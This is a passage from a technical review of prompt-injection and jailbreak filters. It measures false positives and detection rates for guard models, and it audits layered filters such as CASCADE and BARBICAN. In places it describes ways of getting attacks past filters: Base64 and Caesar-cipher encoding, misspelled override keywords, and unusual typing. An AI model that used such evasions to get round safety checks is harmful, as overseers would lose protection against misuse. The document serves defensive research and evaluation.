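Correction clearly beat training in Pruthi and colleagues' test on film reviews, but training did much better in two later studies than it had there. It recovered about 60% of the loss from random typos in Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas's search system, and about 70% of the loss in David and colleagues' probe. Neither study tested a corrector on the same task. The nearest comparison is Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas's test of deleting every misspelled word. Deletion worked nearly as well as training when the word was unimportant, but it was worse than leaving the typo in place when the word was important. A corrector that replaces unknown words with "a" would probably have the same weakness.

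The results may differ because of the words involved. In Pruthi and colleagues' test, training was weakest on new words, and the search system also did worst on words that were rare in its training data. An attacker who wants to override instructions has fewer words to choose from than a film reviewer, so training on misspelled attacks might cover most of the important ones. No experiment described here tests that directly.

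A corrector also cannot repair every typing error that affects a detector. Of the five kinds of error in *Latent Undertow*, only two, both wrong letters, are spelling mistakes. The other three concern punctuation and capitals, which a spelling corrector may leave alone. A probe reads the states of the model that answers the user, so to check corrected text without changing the model's answer, the developer would have to run the model a second time on the corrected copy.

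For encoded text, however, a front end may be essential. Ahmed and colleagues' classifier caught 7 of 100 attacks written in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, and all 100 when a program decoded them first. They do not report how many false positives the decoding step added. This result does not carry over to spelling correction, because a misspelled word may have more than one correct answer, whereas decoding has only one.

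## Tests that use legitimate inputs to count false positives

A test that contains only attacks, like the one in OWASP's guide, cannot be used to measure how often a filter would block legitimate users. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, point this out about one of their own tests. The small guard they trained, a model that labels a text as safe or unsafe, caught 91% of 156 Russian attacks that they had set aside until training was over. The set contains no legitimate requests, so they could not calculate a false-positive rate from it. Seven of the nineteen groups of benchmarks in their main comparison also contain only attacks.

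A combined score can hide over-blocking even when a test includes legitimate inputs. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A filter that flags every input has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of attacks $\pi$ in the test set, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. If 90% of the test inputs are attacks, this useless filter has an F1 of 0.95. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards on XSafety, a public collection of prompts, and the guard with the highest F1, 0.960, flagged every harmless prompt. Among the 31 guards with a false-positive rate below 95%, the best F1 was 0.675.

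### How researchers build benign test sets

The simplest benign test set is a sample of ordinary requests, but most of these look nothing like an attack. Researchers therefore also write harmless texts that resemble attacks in wording, topic or spelling. For example, a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning may share words with an attack. Oblakov and colleagues match topics by pairing harmful requests about drugs with harmless ones about pharmacology. To match spelling, researchers can alter harmless texts in the same ways that attackers alter theirs.

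The experiments below mostly test trained classifiers and language models. None tests a spelling corrector followed by a semantic matcher, so they are only indirect evidence about that combination. Tests of words and topics are most relevant to the semantic matcher, and tests of spelling are most relevant to the spelling corrector.

### Attack words in harmless sentences

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject from words that are common in attacks. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and calculated for each word $w$

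$$\Delta r(w)=R_b(w)-R_m(w)$$

where $R_b$ is its rank in the ordinary prompts and $R_m$ its rank in the attacks. A word that ranks 2,000th in ordinary prompts and 40th in attacks scores 1,960. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed irrelevant words from the top of this list. Three people with security expertise then rated how often each remaining word appears in attacks, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked them all.

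The table gives false-positive rates on these sentences. The last two columns are for PINT, a benchmark from the security company Lakera that contains both harmless texts and injections.

| Detector | One trigger word | Two | Three | PINT false-positive rate | PINT detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 94.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% | 81.6% | 98.3% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 92.9% | 96.5% | 82.9% | 98.3% |
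| PromptGuard | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 53.1% | 94.2% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 2.8% | 88.5% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.7% | 7.1% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 92.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| InjecGuard | 8.8% | 10.6% | 18.6% | 4.6% | 86.4% |

The first three detectors flagged nearly everything, so their high detection rates mean little. ProtectAIv2 looks usable on PINT, with 2.8% false positives, but it flagged about half of the harmless sentences with two or three trigger words. Li and Liu examined how it processed a question about ignoring a warning in code and found that it gave extremely high weight to the word "ignore".

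Sentences with more trigger words generally produced more false positives, but their topics also differed. The 113 sentences with one trigger word include 58 everyday questions and 16 technical ones, while those with three include 19 everyday questions and 41 technical ones. The technical subject matter may account for part of the increase in false positives.

To find words that cause false positives in their own detector, InjecGuard, Li and Liu trained a first version and gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged showed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens and retrained the detector with the sentences included. The false-positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the average detection rate on two attack collections rose from 76.0% to 77.4%.

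Adding more training sentences lowers both the false positive rate and the share of attacks caught, much like raising a detection threshold. With 500 added sentences, the detector caught 80.6% of attacks with 25.4% false positives on NotInject, and with 2,000 it caught 71.1% with 7.4% false positives. The test favours InjecGuard, because the same language model wrote the training sentences and NotInject from the same instructions.

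### Newer guards on the same sentences

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran eight guards on NotInject and found far fewer false positives.

| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
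| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite Guardian's sixfold rise is from 2 flagged sentences to 12. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues developed, flagged none of the 339 sentences. A guard with an actual false-positive rate of 0.9% would also flag none of them about one time in twenty.

The improvement since 2024 is smaller than it appears from the two tables, because the tables cover different kinds of detector. The guards in the second table check for harmful content, such as instructions for violence, which a word like "ignore" does not indicate. Llama Guard 3 had the same low false positive rates in 2024, when it caught only 16.9% of the injections in PINT. Lek and colleagues do not report how many injections the other guards catch.

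LLaDA-Guard also works differently from most guards. It hides parts of a text and measures how well a language model can restore them when told that the text is safe, and again when told that it is unsafe. The score for a text $x$ is

$$s(x)=\log p(x\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(x\mid\text{safe})$$

and the guard flags the text if the score is above zero. Every word contributes to the score, which should make it harder for one alarming word to decide the result. The method does not remove the problem, however. On PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, LLaDA-Guard flagged 12.1%. WildGuard flagged 23.0% and Llama Guard 3 only 5.2%.

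### Attack words in the context of an application

A filter may judge a sentence containing a suspicious word more easily if it knows what the application is for. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) tested detectors on requests to six kinds of assistant: Python programming, shares, films, travel, Covid and shopping. Each attack begins with a normal request for that assistant, continues with a phrase that changes the subject, and ends with a harmful instruction. The harmless prompts follow the same structure, but their middle phrase contains trigger words from NotInject and they end with another reasonable request.

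| Detector | False-positive rate, Python | False-positive rate, other assistants | Detection rate, Python | Detection rate, other assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 27.1% | 43.3–82.3% | 69.4% | 70.8–85.0% |
| PromptGuard | 24.1% | 99.7–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Deepset | 100% | 16.9–83.1% | 100% | 98.6–99.5% |
| Fmops | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 0.9% | 98.3–99.7% | 64.4% | 0–1.7% |
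| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 3.1–13.2% | 86.3% | 83.6–92.7% |
| CaptureGuard | 2.1% | 0–2.1% | 100% | 99.9–100% |

Fmops had no false positives because it flagged nothing at all, so testing only on benign inputs can be as misleading as testing only on attacks.

The rows for Fmops and InjecGuard are hard to believe. Fmops flagged about 94% of the harmless sentences in Li and Liu's test but none here. For five assistants, InjecGuard flagged nearly every harmless prompt and almost none of the attacks, so reversing its answers would make nearly all of them correct. Both results would make sense if the evaluation had swapped the labels "safe" and "attack" for these detectors. The paper does not discuss this possibility, and the two rows are weak evidence about either detector.

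The harmless prompts are also somewhat artificial. One contains a question about how Python functions work, followed by "Also, once that's obeyed" and a request for a demonstration. Few users write like this, so the false-positive rates may be higher than in practice. GPT-4o wrote the prompts and was also one of the detectors. People agreed with its classifications about 90% of the time, so differences of a few percentage points may reflect disputed labels.

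Kholkar and Ahuja trained CaptureGuard on prompts of the same design, with a separate version for each of three assistants. No version flagged more than 2.1% of the harmless prompts for its own assistant. This low false-positive rate did not carry over to NotInject, the source of the trigger words, where CaptureGuard flagged 21.0% of the prompts, compared with 12.7% for InjecGuard.

### Oddly typed legitimate text

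Unlike these tests, the HiveTraceGuard-Pro evaluation changes the spelling of harmless texts, so it is the closest measurement here of what happens to legitimate users whose typing looks unusual.

Oblakov and colleagues altered 450 harmless and 345 harmful Russian requests in eight ways. The guard's false-positive rate rose from 5.3% on the original requests to 13.9% on the altered ones, and its detection rate fell from 95.9% to 87.7%.

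| Alteration | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 95.9% |
| All small letters | 3.3% | 95.4% |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 93.0% |
| Random capitals | 19.3% | 86.4% |
| Inserted symbols | 8.4% | 90.1% |
| Replaced symbols | 12.7% | 87.8% |
| Russian written in Latin letters | 13.1% | 91.9% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% | 87.5% |
| Informal rewriting | 10.7% | 69.3% |

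The guard's false-positive rate was highest for harmless requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Russian speakers often switch between Russian and Latin layouts, and someone who forgets to switch types "ghbdtn" instead of "привет" ("hi"). The guard flagged about one in four of these requests, roughly five times the rate for the same requests typed normally.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro has no normalising front end. If one converted requests in capitals or random capitals to small letters, the guard would receive exactly the text in the table's "all small letters" row. It would then flag 3.3% of the harmless requests instead of 17.3% or 19.3%, and catch 95.4% of the harmful ones instead of 93.0% or 86.4%.

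It is harder to decide whether to correct text typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Each key stands for one Russian letter, so a program can reverse the mistake once it detects it. But if the program wrongly concludes that the user meant to write Russian, it turns a Latin-letter name or a line of code into nonsense.

None of the eight alterations is an ordinary spelling mistake, such as a missing letter or a swapped pair of letters. The results show that unusual typing can raise the false-positive rate of a guard that does not correct it, but they do not show how much a spelling corrector would help.

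### Other guards and the limits of retraining

Oblakov and colleagues ran fourteen other guards on the same Russian requests. The table shows six of the fifteen.

| Guard | False-positive rate, clean | False-positive rate, altered | Detection rate, clean | Detection rate, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 2% | 13% | 95% | 87% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 3% | 5% | 92% | 85% |
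| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | 3% | 3% | 90% | 79% |
| SingGuard, 2 billion | 1% | 4% | 88% | 76% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 7% | 12% | 86% | 79% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 7% | 24% | 62% | 84% |

The clean false-positive rates come from a larger and easier set of 4,234 harmless requests, which is why HiveTraceGuard-Pro's rate starts at 2% here rather than 5.3%. This also means that some of the increase in every row comes from harder texts rather than the alterations. Comparisons within the altered-text column are fairer because every guard received the same altered texts. The larger Qwen3Guard caught almost as many altered attacks as HiveTraceGuard-Pro with less than half the false positives, but it took about ten times as long per request.

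Llama Guard 4 caught more attacks after they were altered. The share of harmless requests it flagged also more than tripled, so it was probably reacting to the unusual typing itself. In a test that used only attacks, the higher detection rate would have looked like an improvement.

The developers repeatedly retrained HiveTraceGuard-Pro to reduce its false positives. One change to the mix of altered training texts lowered the false-positive rate for wrong-layout requests from 35.8% to 26.2%, but the share of harmful requests it missed rose from 6.1% to 12.5%. A later version had a 22.2% false-positive rate on wrong-layout text, but the team rejected it because it missed 11.6% of altered attacks in a separate check, compared with 9.7% before. None of six further rounds of added data reduced both error rates on altered text, and neither did a change in the training objective.

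The team considered training on labels from a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, but that model flagged 82.7% of harmless wrong-layout requests in a sample where HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 25.3%. All the retraining used the same small model, so the experiments can't show whether the trade-off comes from the data or from the model's size. The team also did not test a front end, which could avoid the trade-off for alterations it can reliably reverse.

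The evaluation has other limits. The team wrote the Russian test set, used it to choose between versions of the guard, and has not released it. The harmful class covers much more than prompt injection, including drugs and weapons. HiveTraceGuard-Pro also blocks too much ordinary text in some collections. On XSTest, a public set that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, it flagged 35.6% of the harmless prompts, while the median for all the guards was 10.0%.

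### Treating odd spelling as evidence of an attack

A filter can also use odd spelling as a reason to flag a text instead of correcting it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, do this by counting the average number of characters per token:

$$\text{CPT}(x)=\frac{\text{characters in } x}{\text{tokens in } x}$$

Encoded text breaks into more and shorter tokens than ordinary English. In one example, a passage of 613 characters uses 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, it uses 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags any text with fewer than about 2.7 to 2.9 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer.

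Zychlinski and Kainan took 19,816 ordinary English prompts from seven public collections and encoded each in five ways. They report that the filter separated encoded from ordinary prompts with at least 99.1% accuracy. They give no false-positive rate, but it can be estimated from the accuracy. With OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. Each comparison has equal numbers of ordinary and encoded prompts, so even if every error were a false positive, the filter would have flagged at most 0.8% of the ordinary prompts. The identical accuracy suggests that most errors were the same ordinary prompts, flagged in each comparison. The researchers chose the threshold using the same prompts they tested it on, so the rate for new users could be higher.

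This result does not apply to ordinary misspellings. Suppose a message of 480 characters uses 100 tokens, and ten typos add two tokens each. The average falls from 4.8 to 4.0 characters per token, still well above the threshold. The filter would allow this message, but it would also miss an attack with a few misspelled keywords.

Zychlinski and Kainan also apply the threshold to every group of five neighbouring tokens to find short encoded passages inside normal text. A single misspelled word could then trigger a flag if it splits into several short tokens. A message of 100 tokens contains 96 such groups, each of which could cause a false positive. The paper gives an example of this version but does not measure its false-positive rate.

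The basic filter also tends to confuse Chinese and Arabic texts with encoded text, because they have fewer characters per token than English. The paper adds an older tokenizer to recognise these scripts, but again reports no false-positive rate for them.

When a user types Russian with the keyboard set to a Latin layout, each letter is replaced with another, much like in a Caesar cipher. A characters-per-token filter might well flag the result, whereas a front end that detected the mistake would restore an ordinary sentence. A developer could combine the two by trying a correction when the number of characters per token is low, instead of blocking the input.

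### Who bears the false positives

The cost of mistakes on unusual typing depends on how many legitimate messages contain it. If $t$ is that share, $f_0$ the false-positive rate on normally typed messages and $f_1$ the rate on unusually typed ones, the overall rate is

$$f=(1-t)f_0+t f_1$$

With HiveTraceGuard-Pro's rates of 5.3% and 13.9%, and an assumed $t$ of 10%, the overall rate rises only to 6.2%, but the people who write the 10% of messages with typos receive 23% of the false positives. None of the tests described here measures how often users make typos, so a developer would have to estimate $t$ from the application's own messages.

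The tests also provide little evidence about which groups of writers would be affected. NotInject includes 84 sentences in its multilingual category, but Li and Liu give no separate false-positive rate for them. In Oblakov and colleagues' comparison, the prompts that mix several languages are all attacks. None of the tests includes a separate rate for dialect, second-language writing or personal names. CAPTURE has questions about programming, but these don't test code itself, in which a spelling corrector may alter variable names.

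The evidence on differences between topics is better. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 24.5% of harmless requests on topics close to weapons and none of those on topics close to drugs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on classifiers that Anthropic developed as filters for its Claude models, reports a similar contrast within chemistry. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of questions written by specialists. Larger classifiers with the same resistance to attacks generally had fewer false positives on such questions, so the classifiers' limited ability was part of the problem.

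### Refusal rates on live traffic

Only live traffic shows how often users write the kinds of text that a filter gets wrong. Anthropic has published figures from live traffic for two generations of its classifiers, which focus on a narrow range of dangerous subjects, such as chemical weapons. These classifiers use neither spelling correction nor matching against stored attacks, but the figures show what a deployed filter can achieve.

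Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the 2025 work, reports that the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. On live Claude.ai traffic, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The increase may still be real, in which case it would amount to 3,800 additional refusals per million queries.

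In the second generation, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe that needs little compute monitors Claude's internal states for all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic from December 2025, measured in a shadow deployment, where the system classified real queries without affecting the answers. In separate attack tests, nobody found a single jailbreak that made the model answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

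The 0.38% figure is an increase in refusals, while the 0.05% figure is the share of all queries that the new system would refuse, so the two are not directly comparable. The 0.05% also includes any real attacks, so it is not a false-positive rate. But if nearly all queries are legitimate, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%, or 500 per million queries.

A refusal rate doesn't count inputs that a filter sends to a reviewer. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that one configuration of CASCADE sent 68.5% of the inputs in their test to a reviewer. The overall refusal rate can also be low when the rate for a small group is high. If specialists send one query in 1,000 and a filter wrongly refuses 26% of their queries, those refusals add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate.

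## Ablations and audits of complete layered filters

An overall refusal rate does not show which layer of a filter causes its errors. Researchers usually study this by ablation, removing or altering a component and running the test again. No description of the complete filters below mentions a spelling corrector, so their ablations are evidence about semantic matching and how to test a layered filter, but not about spelling correction.

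### CASCADE with and without its later stages

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited CASCADE, their own filter for language models that use external tools, by examining its recorded decisions on 3,479 attacks and 1,521 benign texts. They ran the filter in three configurations. The figures below count a referral as a flag.

| Configuration | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone rules | 61.05% | 6.05% |
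| Pipeline of rules, semantic matching and a final decision step | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| The same pipeline with a language model that reviews unclear cases | 94.77% | 11.70% |

The pipeline in the second row uses different rules from the stand-alone engine in the first and adds two further stages, so the increases of 34 percentage points in detection and about 6 points in false positives cannot be attributed to semantic matching alone. The pipeline's own rule module gave the same risk score as the stand-alone engine for only 1,293 of the 5,000 texts.

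The pipeline also recorded its rule module's decisions, which allows a better comparison. Alone, the module would have caught 83.53% of attacks and flagged 52.66% of benign texts. The later stages cleared 750 of its 801 benign flags and added 127 new ones, leaving 178. Among the attacks, they dropped 77 correct flags and added 468. On these totals, the later stages reduced false positives more than they improved detection. Even this comparison does not isolate semantic matching, because the decision step combines the similarity score with the rule module's output and applies additional rules of its own.

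The audit did not test normalisation separately either. CASCADE's documented character clean-up is part of the stand-alone engine, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did not audit the patterns in the pipeline's module.

### Test wrappers that gave away the answer

The rule module's very high false-positive rate results mostly from the test collection. Almost two thirds of the records are texts inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate messages from a software tool. Nearly all of these texts also appear unwrapped in the collection. The developers used four of the wrappers, which contain suspicious wording of their own, only for attacks, and the fifth, which is neutral, only for benign texts.

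A program that checked only the wrapper, not the text inside it, would catch 72.84% of the attacks with no false positives. It would catch more attacks and produce fewer false positives than the 93 patterns of the stand-alone rules.

Wrapping a text also changed how often the pipeline flagged it. The pipeline flagged 21.15% of benign texts without a wrapper and 3.21% of the same texts with one. For attacks, the rate rose from 86.00% to 97.99%. The next table, calculated from the paper's counts for each wrapper, separates the two kinds of record.

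| Component | Detection, unwrapped | False positives, unwrapped | Detection, wrapped | False positives, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone rules | 44.0% | 6.3% | 67.4% | 5.8% |
| Rule module in the pipeline | 45.4% | 7.0% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Complete pipeline | 86.1% | 19.9% | 98.0% | 3.2% |

On unwrapped texts, the two sets of rules have similar error rates. The later stages nearly double the detection rate and nearly triple the false-positive rate on these texts, the opposite of their effect in the totals. At least 723 of the 750 false positives they cleared were on wrapped texts.

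Ordinary messages have no such wrapper, so the unwrapped figures are a better guide to them. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were attacks, the later stages would catch about 41 more of them and raise about 1,280 more false alarms.

Many of these false alarms would be hard to explain to a user. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight texts chosen at random from the 143 labelled benign that the pipeline flagged but the stand-alone rules did not. Four were ordinary requests, such as how to repair a cracked pipe or what a company's customer-service number is. Another was a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, which the source collection had wrongly labelled benign. The similarity scores of the 143 texts were so close together that a higher threshold would have removed many correct detections along with the false positives.

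Other injection tests have similar flaws. Kale and Vishwanath found that a classifier given only position in the conversation and text length could reach an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation of probes. A developer can check a test for this flaw by training a simple classifier on such superficial features and comparing its results with the filter's.

### Reference texts and thresholds from the test data

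CASCADE's reference set also overlaps with the test collection. Of the set's 561 distinct texts, 412 appear there word for word, accounting for 609 records. Without those records, detection rises from 94.77% to 94.94% and the false-positive rate falls from 11.70% to 9.94%, so the overlap does not seem to inflate the results.

The totals are misleading here too, because nine in ten of the shared records are unwrapped and removing them makes the test easier. Among unwrapped attacks, the pipeline caught 92.41% of those in the reference set and 83.18% of the others. Its false-positive rate on unwrapped benign texts was 21.77% for those in the reference set and 19.01% for the rest. The difference in detection may have other causes, but a matcher has an obvious advantage on attacks it has already stored.

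The developers also had no separate data for choosing thresholds. Their records conflict on how they made the choice, but every version involves texts from the same collection. The published rates are therefore probably better than the filter would achieve on new texts, by an unknown amount. The usual confidence intervals do not account for this error, because they reflect only the variation from one sample of texts to another.

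The thresholds also changed during the test, because a calibration component supplied different values for roughly the first 50 inputs. The pipeline blocked 24 attacks among those inputs for exceeding the upper threshold, and none for that reason afterwards. Twelve of the 24 texts appeared again later in the run, and the pipeline referred them instead of blocking them. Shuffling the inputs would have changed which texts it blocked.

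### Counting referrals as flags

CASCADE's results depend heavily on whether a referral counts as a flag.

| Configuration | Detection and false positives, referrals counted | Detection and false positives, only blocks counted | Share of inputs referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 94.77% and 11.70% | 0.80% and 1.51% | 68.5% |
| Pipeline with language-model review | 94.77% and 11.70% | 42.28% and 4.73% | 38.6% |

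Without the language model, CASCADE blocked only 51 texts and referred 3,424. It blocked benign texts at almost twice the rate of attacks. All 23 benign blocks, a rate of 1.51%, came from a component designed to check the model's answers for leaked credentials, not from the rules or the semantic matcher. The test included no answers, so the pipeline ran this check on the first 100 characters of the input and blocked a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

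The pipeline referred 94.0% of attacks and 10.2% of benign texts to a reviewer. Its overall referral rate was high partly because about 70% of the test inputs were attacks. If only 1% of inputs were attacks, the same rates would send about 11% of traffic to a reviewer, and about nine in ten of the referred inputs would be benign. A service with a million messages a day would then need about 110,000 reviews a day.

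The language model, Llama 3, reduced the reviewers' work without changing the totals for flagged texts. It changed 1,492 texts from referred to blocked, including 1,443 attacks and 49 benign texts. It also judged 90 referred texts harmless, but a rule in the decision step prevented it from releasing any of them. If the pipeline had accepted these verdicts, it would have released 57 benign texts and 33 attacks, resulting in a detection rate of 93.8% and a false-positive rate of 8.0%.

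An evaluator who reported only the first column of rates would find no difference between the two configurations, even though one blocks thirty times as many inputs as the other. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend publishing how many inputs were allowed, referred and blocked next to the error rates.

### BARBICAN and the meaning of "switched off"

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* studies BARBICAN, a second filter from the same group. BARBICAN decodes obfuscated text, applies phrase rules, and compares each input's embedding with the centres of known attack categories. Inputs with intermediate scores go to an arbitrator, a small neural classifier. The filter is "fail-closed", meaning it blocks any input that no stage resolves.

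Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested a layered filter on 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. They then measured the arbitrator's contribution by deletion, which switches a stage off, and by substitution, which leaves the stage in place but replaces all its verdicts with the same answer.

| Treatment of the arbitrator | Changed decisions | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | – | 80.67% | 4.16% |
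| Off, and its inputs continue as allowed | 674 | 75.29% | 4.15% |
| Off, and its inputs remain unresolved | 135 | not reported | not reported |
| Off, and the gateway uses its built-in fallback | 12 | 80.77% | 4.16% |
| On, but always answers "malicious" | 12 | 80.77% | 4.16% |
| On, but always answers "benign" | 140 | 79.55% | 4.16% |

The three deletion results differ because switching off the arbitrator does not determine what happens to the 7,453 inputs it would have received. In the second row, the gateway treats them as allowed. A later safety rule still blocks 6,767 of them, and 686 get through. Twelve of those also get through in normal operation, so 674 decisions change. A standard ablation would attribute these changes to the arbitrator, but most occur because the inputs no longer count as unresolved, so the default block does not apply to them.

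Substitution avoids this problem because the inputs keep their status and only the verdicts change. The verdicts can affect only the 152 inputs mentioned earlier, all of which are attacks. If the arbitrator always answers "malicious", the gateway also blocks the 12 of these that it normally releases, so it does slightly better than with the arbitrator's real verdicts. If the arbitrator always answers "benign", the gateway releases the other 140 as well.

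Improving the arbitrator made almost no difference to the gateway's overall performance. The researchers found that a wrong setting had been distorting the arbitrator's input. Correcting it raised the arbitrator's AUC from 0.392 to 0.855, but the gateway's detection rate fell slightly, to 80.34%, and its false positives did not change. The corrected arbitrator classified more inputs as benign, but because of the gateway's other rules, the only additional inputs released were attacks.

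Replacing the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector, changed only 16 decisions. The detector correctly recognised 202 benign inputs, but the gateway released none of them. Putting the same detector in the earlier semantic stage instead changed 1,015 decisions, raising detection to 81.31% and lowering false positives to 3.69%. The semantic stage has more influence because its score helps determine which inputs go to the arbitrator.

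A late stage can still be useful if it receives enough benign inputs and can release them. The researchers simulated a filter in which Prompt Guard 2 decided clear cases and Llama Guard 3 decided most of the others. About half of the inputs that reached Llama Guard 3 were attacks. The whole filter caught 90.96% of attacks with 11.86% false positives. When every Llama Guard 3 verdict was set to "malicious", the filter caught 92.22% of attacks with 20.90% false positives. Llama Guard 3 therefore removed over two fifths of the false positives while lowering detection by only 1.26 percentage points.

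Studies of layered defences usually measure a component's contribution by deleting it. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 such defences and found that the evaluations of 16 removed or isolated components. None of the 19 evaluations replaced a component with one that always returns the same verdict. None reported what share of the inputs reaching a later stage were attacks, and only one fully explained what happened to the inputs of a deleted stage.

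### BARBICAN's stored attacks and its results on new data

BARBICAN also has a similarity memory that compares inputs with 118 stored patterns. Of the tests in these audits, removing this memory comes closest to isolating how a reference set affects the number of benign prompts rejected. Removing it lowered detection from 80.67% to 78.61% and false positives from 4.16% to 2.51%. With the memory, the filter caught 258 more attacks and flagged 206 more benign prompts.

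When half of the inputs are attacks, the memory adds nearly as many false alarms as detections. With 100 attacks among 10,000 inputs, the same rates would give about two more detections and 163 more false alarms. The memory's net benefit in the test, 52 fewer errors, was not statistically significant once the researchers grouped near-identical prompts.

The contents of BARBICAN's memory seem to matter much more than whether it has one. An older version, whose memory still held entries from the test collection, caught 97.77% of attacks but flagged 64.52% of benign prompts. The next version tested, whose memory the developers had cleaned, caught 80.72% of attacks and flagged 4.16% of benign prompts. Other changes between the versions may have contributed to the difference.

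The results on the main test collection did not carry over to other data. The group's own generator produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts, and the developers had written five of the gateway's rules for patterns typical of that generator. Removing those rules lowered detection to 73.18%, with 4.02% false positives. On a separate set of 900 attacks and 1,103 benign texts from public collections, the complete gateway caught 31.2% of attacks and flagged 18.0% of benign texts. Prompt Guard 2 alone caught 78.2% of attacks and flagged 16.9% of benign texts.

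A single public detector was therefore far better on new data than the layered filter, at about the same false-positive rate. Layers may still be useful, since BARBICAN's components were weak outside their own test. An ablation on the original collection could not have revealed the problem, because it only compares versions of the same filter.

### Other layered filters

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* provides the most complete ablation, testing every combination of its three layers. The first layer normalises characters, searches for phrases and runs a classifier on the input's embedding. The second labels retrieved documents as less trustworthy than the developer's instructions, and the third checks the model's answer. The researchers ran each combination on 284 attacks and 224 benign questions, and averaged the results over three language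 models.

| Active layers | Successful attacks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Document labels | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input and document labels | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input and output | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Document labels and output | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The complete framework has fewer false positives (4.8%) than the input layer alone (5.1%), even though later layers cannot release a question that the input layer has blocked. The paper's explanation is that the document labels stop injections before they reach the output check. But the benign questions contain no injections, so this would not reduce false positives. The difference is also less than one question in 224. The data do not support the conclusion that adding layers reduced false positives.

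The paper also calculates a "detection rate" by subtracting the share of successful attacks from 100%. A chatbot with no filter therefore has a detection rate of 28.6%, because the models did not follow every attack. The input layer's rate of 55.8% likewise includes attacks that would have failed without the filter.

The benign questions were customer-support questions from a general collection, so few of them are likely to resemble attacks. On its own, the semantic classifier caught 72.2% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 5.1%, the same rate as the whole input layer. The phrase search therefore seems to have added few or no false positives, although the paper does not test it separately.

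Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, give separate error rates for three components. They unusually treat benign prompts as the positive class, so their "specificity" of 96.5% is the share of attacks that the main classifier blocks. They cite this figure as evidence that the classifier rarely blocks benign prompts, but their "sensitivity" of 87.0% means that it blocked 13.0% of them. The published rates imply that the test included about 710 benign prompts.

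Two other detectors, which run together as one stage, blocked 50.62% of the 1,456 attacks and 5.5% of benign prompts. Adding a stage that compares prompts with a store of known attacks by embedding did not change the share of attacks blocked. The main classifier blocked 96.50% of attacks, both alone and combined with the two detectors and the store.

Rao and colleagues tested these stacks only on attacks, so they report no false-positive rate for them. Any stage can block a prompt, so the largest stack must block at least the 13.0% of benign prompts that its main classifier blocks. Rao and colleagues also report that no attack succeeded against this stack, but 51 attacks got through it and failed because of the language model behind it.

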